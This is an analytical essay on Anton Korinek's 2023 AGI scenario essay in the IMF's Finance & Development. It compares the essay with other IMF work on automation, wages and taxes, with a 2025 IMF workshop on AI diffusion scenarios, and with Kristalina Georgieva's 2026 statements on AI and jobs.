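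A more serious weakness of his ten-year projection, which runs to the mid-2030s, is that it assumes AI never learns physical work. Yet Korinek thought in 2024 that robots would likely be able to do all of it within 20 years. If they can do it sooner, displaced accountants may have to compete with machines for the jobs they hoped to move into.

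## How unusual the essay was for the IMF, and what the Fund did next

Korinek did not work for the IMF. His essay appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of the Fund's magazine, Finance & Development. According to the issue's masthead, opinions belong to the authors and do not necessarily reflect IMF policy. Readers could still easily mistake the essay for an official warning, because the IMF lends to countries in crisis and advises its member governments on economic policy.

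IMF economists put similar disclaimers on their own research, as Melina did in *Gen-AI*, a set of slides about a staff study of AI and jobs. So the essay's disclaimer is weak evidence of how far it departed from the Fund's thinking. Better evidence comes from comparing the essay with what IMF economists and the magazine's other contributors were writing at the time.

### The other articles in the issue

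The lead article, by Brynjolfsson and Unger of Stanford, described good and bad futures for productivity, inequality and the market power of large firms, without giving dates or probabilities. In their best case, AI speeds up research, including research on AI, and the economy grows permanently faster. Even their high-inequality future has no mass unemployment, because displaced workers crowd into low-paid jobs as nannies, doormen and hospital orderlies. In Korinek's AGI scenarios, workers can't fall back on those jobs because machines do them too.

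Acemoglu and Johnson, economists at MIT, objected to AGI as a goal. They argued that researchers who try to match people at every cognitive task will build machines that replace workers, when AI could help to train teachers, electricians and plumbers. Korinek was not the only contributor to print odds on a radical outcome. Acemoglu and Johnson cited an estimate from industry insiders of a 10 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year, but they presented it as an example of unwarranted optimism.

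These economists thought governments could steer AI toward helping workers, while Korinek largely took its progress as given and considered how governments should prepare. If governments can steer AI, those that only prepare for its effects are neglecting a powerful tool. But Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in the same issue that the governments and companies able to restrain AI are competing to lead in it, which is a reason to doubt that anyone will steer it.

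IMF officials were willing to publish alarming claims. Gita Gopinath, then the Fund's first deputy managing director, and Hervé Tourpe, who headed its Digital Advisory Unit, both cited a statement by AI leaders that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three IMF economists, Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri, wrote a few sentences about AGI and called it "so-far-hypothetical". They also reported that experts surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in 2019 had expected computers to write as well as the top quarter of people by 2050, but later moved that date to 2024.

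### Earlier IMF work on robots and jobs

Berg had worried about automation for years. In 2018, he published *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer Is Yes)* with Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna. As Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri summarize it, the paper treats robots and AI as a new kind of capital that replaces some groups of workers and makes others more productive. Society may end up richer, but capital owners receive a larger share of income, and many workers' real wages could fall during a transition that might last decades.

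IMF economists had therefore studied falling wages before Korinek wrote about them. In the 2018 analysis, the losses fall mainly on people who are already badly off, while skilled workers gain, but in Korinek's AGI scenarios, machines eventually replace skilled workers as well.

The Fund's best-known figures on AI measure exposure, which is the share of jobs whose tasks AI could affect, for better or worse. In the staff note *Gen-AI* (2024), Cazzaniga and seven coauthors estimated that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies are exposed. They thought AI might widen inequality, but that most workers' incomes could surge if productivity rose enough. In June 2024, the Fund's Fiscal Affairs Department followed with a note on how taxes and public spending could spread the gains. Gopinath discussed that note at an event described in IPS's *Fiscal Policy Can Help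 Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024).

A government can't use exposure figures to determine which of Korinek's scenarios it is in, because an accountant's job counts as exposed in all three. The IMF was still using the 40 percent figure in October 2026, after almost three years of rapid progress in AI.

I think the essay was unusual for an IMF publication only in that Korinek put dates and odds on AGI and asked finance ministries to plan for it. Others in and around the Fund had already written about wage losses, self-improving AI and even extinction.

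### What Korinek advised governments to do

Korinek's main recommendation was that governments stress-test their own institutions against each AI scenario, much as bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a severe recession. He listed policies that AGI might affect, including taxation, safety nets, monetary policy, financial regulation, and industrial and development strategy.

As an example of how a test might work, suppose a government gets all its revenue from a 30 percent tax on wages. In the traditional scenario, revenue falls from 20 percent of output to 17 percent in the long run. In the earlier worked example of rapid automation, it falls to 5 percent, even though output grows by almost a third. To bring revenue back to 20 percent of output, the government would also have to tax capital income at about 18 percent. A finance ministry that ran this test would learn that it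 needs a working tax on capital before wages collapse.

Korinek suggested gradual reforms to taxes and safety nets, and new programs such as small basic incomes that governments could scale up when necessary. Even a small program would give the government a list of recipients and a way to pay them. The plan also relies on the expert teams Korinek wanted to regularly update the odds of each scenario, since someone has to decide when to expand the payments.

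Gopinath also called for flexible safety nets and for tax systems that don't encourage firms to replace workers indiscriminately. But her labor-market proposals were meant to keep people in work, whereas a basic income would still help if there were little work left.

### The December 2025 workshop

Two years after the essay, the IMF hosted a workshop on transformative AI with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a University of Virginia group that Korinek led. The program, *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), discusses preparing for "out-of-distribution events", meaning events unlike those in past data. On the first day, IMF staff heard talks by researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and the think tank RAND. On the second, a smaller group met privately to work through two scenarios.

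*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF Note from April, describes the results. Era Dabla-Norris, deputy director of the Fiscal Affairs Department, guided the work. She was an adviser to the magazine's editor when the essay came out, and in 2026 she and Korinek wrote *AI Futures*, a Peterson Institute for International Economics post on scenario planning. The Note does not cite the 2023 essay, so it is unclear whether the essay helped bring about the workshop. By then, though, Korinek was working directly with senior IMF officials.

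About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts took part in the closed session. They split into six groups, each of which considered one scenario and a few topics, such as financial stability or migration. In the first round, they assumed that governments would leave their policies unchanged. In the second, they discussed the responses they thought likely or important. If the participants split evenly, fewer than 25 people considered each scenario. They had no economic model to calculate the outcomes, so the findings are informed opinions and give no estimates of how far wages or tax revenue would fall.

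Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and be able to do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. The organizers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies. Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is much faster than the median economic forecast.

The two scenarios differ in diffusion, the spread of AI through firms and countries. In "baseline diffusion", strict regulation, job protection, public hostility and shortages of infrastructure slow its spread. Investors lose confidence in 2027, and companies that borrowed to build data centers get into trouble. In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads quickly with few restrictions, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with almost no employees. As in Korinek's essay, "baseline" does not mean the most likely outcome.

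### From arrival dates to speed of diffusion

| | Korinek's 2023 scenarios | The IMF's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Main difference between scenarios | Whether and when AI can do all human work | How fast AI spreads |
| When AI can do the work | Never, end of 2043 or end of 2028 | Early 2030s |
| Probabilities | More than 10% for each scenario | None |
| Method | Economic model | Group discussion |

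The IMF's design is practical because governments have little control over when AGI arrives, but they influence how quickly people use it through licensing rules, employment law and investment in power grids. The design also corrects a weakness in Korinek and Suh's model, which assumes that firms automate a task as soon as it is profitable. AI's small share of work in 2026 shows how far use can lag behind capability.

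Neither IMF scenario allows for AI progress to stall, so a government can't use them to find out whether a reform would waste money if AGI never came. Korinek's case for hedging depends on that check. The scenarios also have no probabilities, so a government can't judge how much to spend on preparing for either one. Combining a few arrival dates with a few speeds of diffusion would solve the first problem, but there would be more scenarios to analyze.

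If AGI arrives early but spreads slowly, the economy could for several years look much as it would if AGI arrived late, since wages and tax revenue depend on what firms actually automate. But the risks are different, because a change in the law could set off years' worth of automation at once if regulation is holding back technology that already exists, but not if the technology is still 15 years away.

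### Taxes, social insurance and basic income

Participants expected lower employment and wages to reduce income tax revenue, especially under runaway diffusion. They thought the problem would be worst in countries that buy AI services rather than produce them. Higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital can move and countries compete to attract it. Korinek's argument that the winners from AGI can compensate workers depends on governments being able to tax those winners.

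Barhoumi and colleagues recommend taxing economic rents, which are profits beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. They also favor stronger taxes on individuals' capital income and advise against blunt "robot taxes".

Unemployment insurance usually covers people who have recently held a job, so it does little for those who can't find a first one. Participants thought such programs would work less well under rapid diffusion and that governments should loosen the link between benefits and employment. Some doubted that retraining would help much, since the jobs people retrain for may be disappearing too.

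Barhoumi and colleagues are more cautious than Korinek about basic income. They write that extreme cases could increase the pressure to consider it, while he wanted governments to start with small payments. Their own findings support starting early, because they call governments' administrative capacity a binding constraint and warn that runaway diffusion may leave little money for new programs. A government that waits for a crisis would have to build a payment system just as its revenue was falling.

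Borrowing could become harder too. If investors expect AI to bring rapid growth, real interest rates may rise before the growth arrives, which would hurt heavily indebted governments. Barhoumi and colleagues add that there is little sign in current rates that markets expect such growth soon.

The Note also includes a more hopeful view of wages from the first day of the workshop, based on Kording and Marinescu's model. But that model assumes physical work still needs people, while the second day's scenarios assume robots could do most of it.

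### The Fund's position in October 2026

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, spoke about AI repeatedly at the Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. She warned that AI could shift the economy toward capital and away from labor (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026). She was most concerned about young people, because AI may eliminate the routine jobs in which they usually start their careers (Fore, *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, 2026). She called it a myth that AI was reducing the demand for people, but added that this might change.

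Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reports that Georgieva expected a positive net effect on jobs, but that much of the new work would be in services, which she said "don't pay a lot". This is close to the high-inequality future that Brynjolfsson and Unger described in 2023. Her view of the overall balance depended on safeguards. According to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), she wanted both industry self-regulation and government involvement to contain the risks.

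In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) advises governments to review their medium-term budget plans with AI in mind, because AI could reduce labor income and erode the tax base. That is a step toward Korinek's stress test. But she recommends keeping traditional safety nets such as unemployment insurance, which the workshop participants thought would become less effective if AI spread quickly.

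Georgieva also writes that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, an estimate incompatible with Korinek's aggressive scenario. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, about the rate in his traditional scenario, output would be 28 percent higher after ten years instead of 22 percent. At the 18 percent growth that follows full automation in both AGI scenarios, output would grow more than fivefold in ten years.

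The baseline scenario, where full automation is still 17 years away, is harder to rule out. With capital held fixed, Korinek and Suh's formulas give growth of about 1.5 percent a year from automation over the next decade, compared with 0.7 percent in the traditional scenario. Investment would widen the gap, but it starts at only about 0.8 percentage points. A government that saw growth rise by half a point could not safely rule out that AGI was on its way.

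A small gain in growth is also compatible with a "tsunami" for workers. An extra half a point of growth a year raises output by about 5 percent over a decade. If labor's share of income is 60 percent, a three-point fall in that share would cancel workers' part of the gain, and a larger fall would leave them worse off as a group than they would have been without AI.
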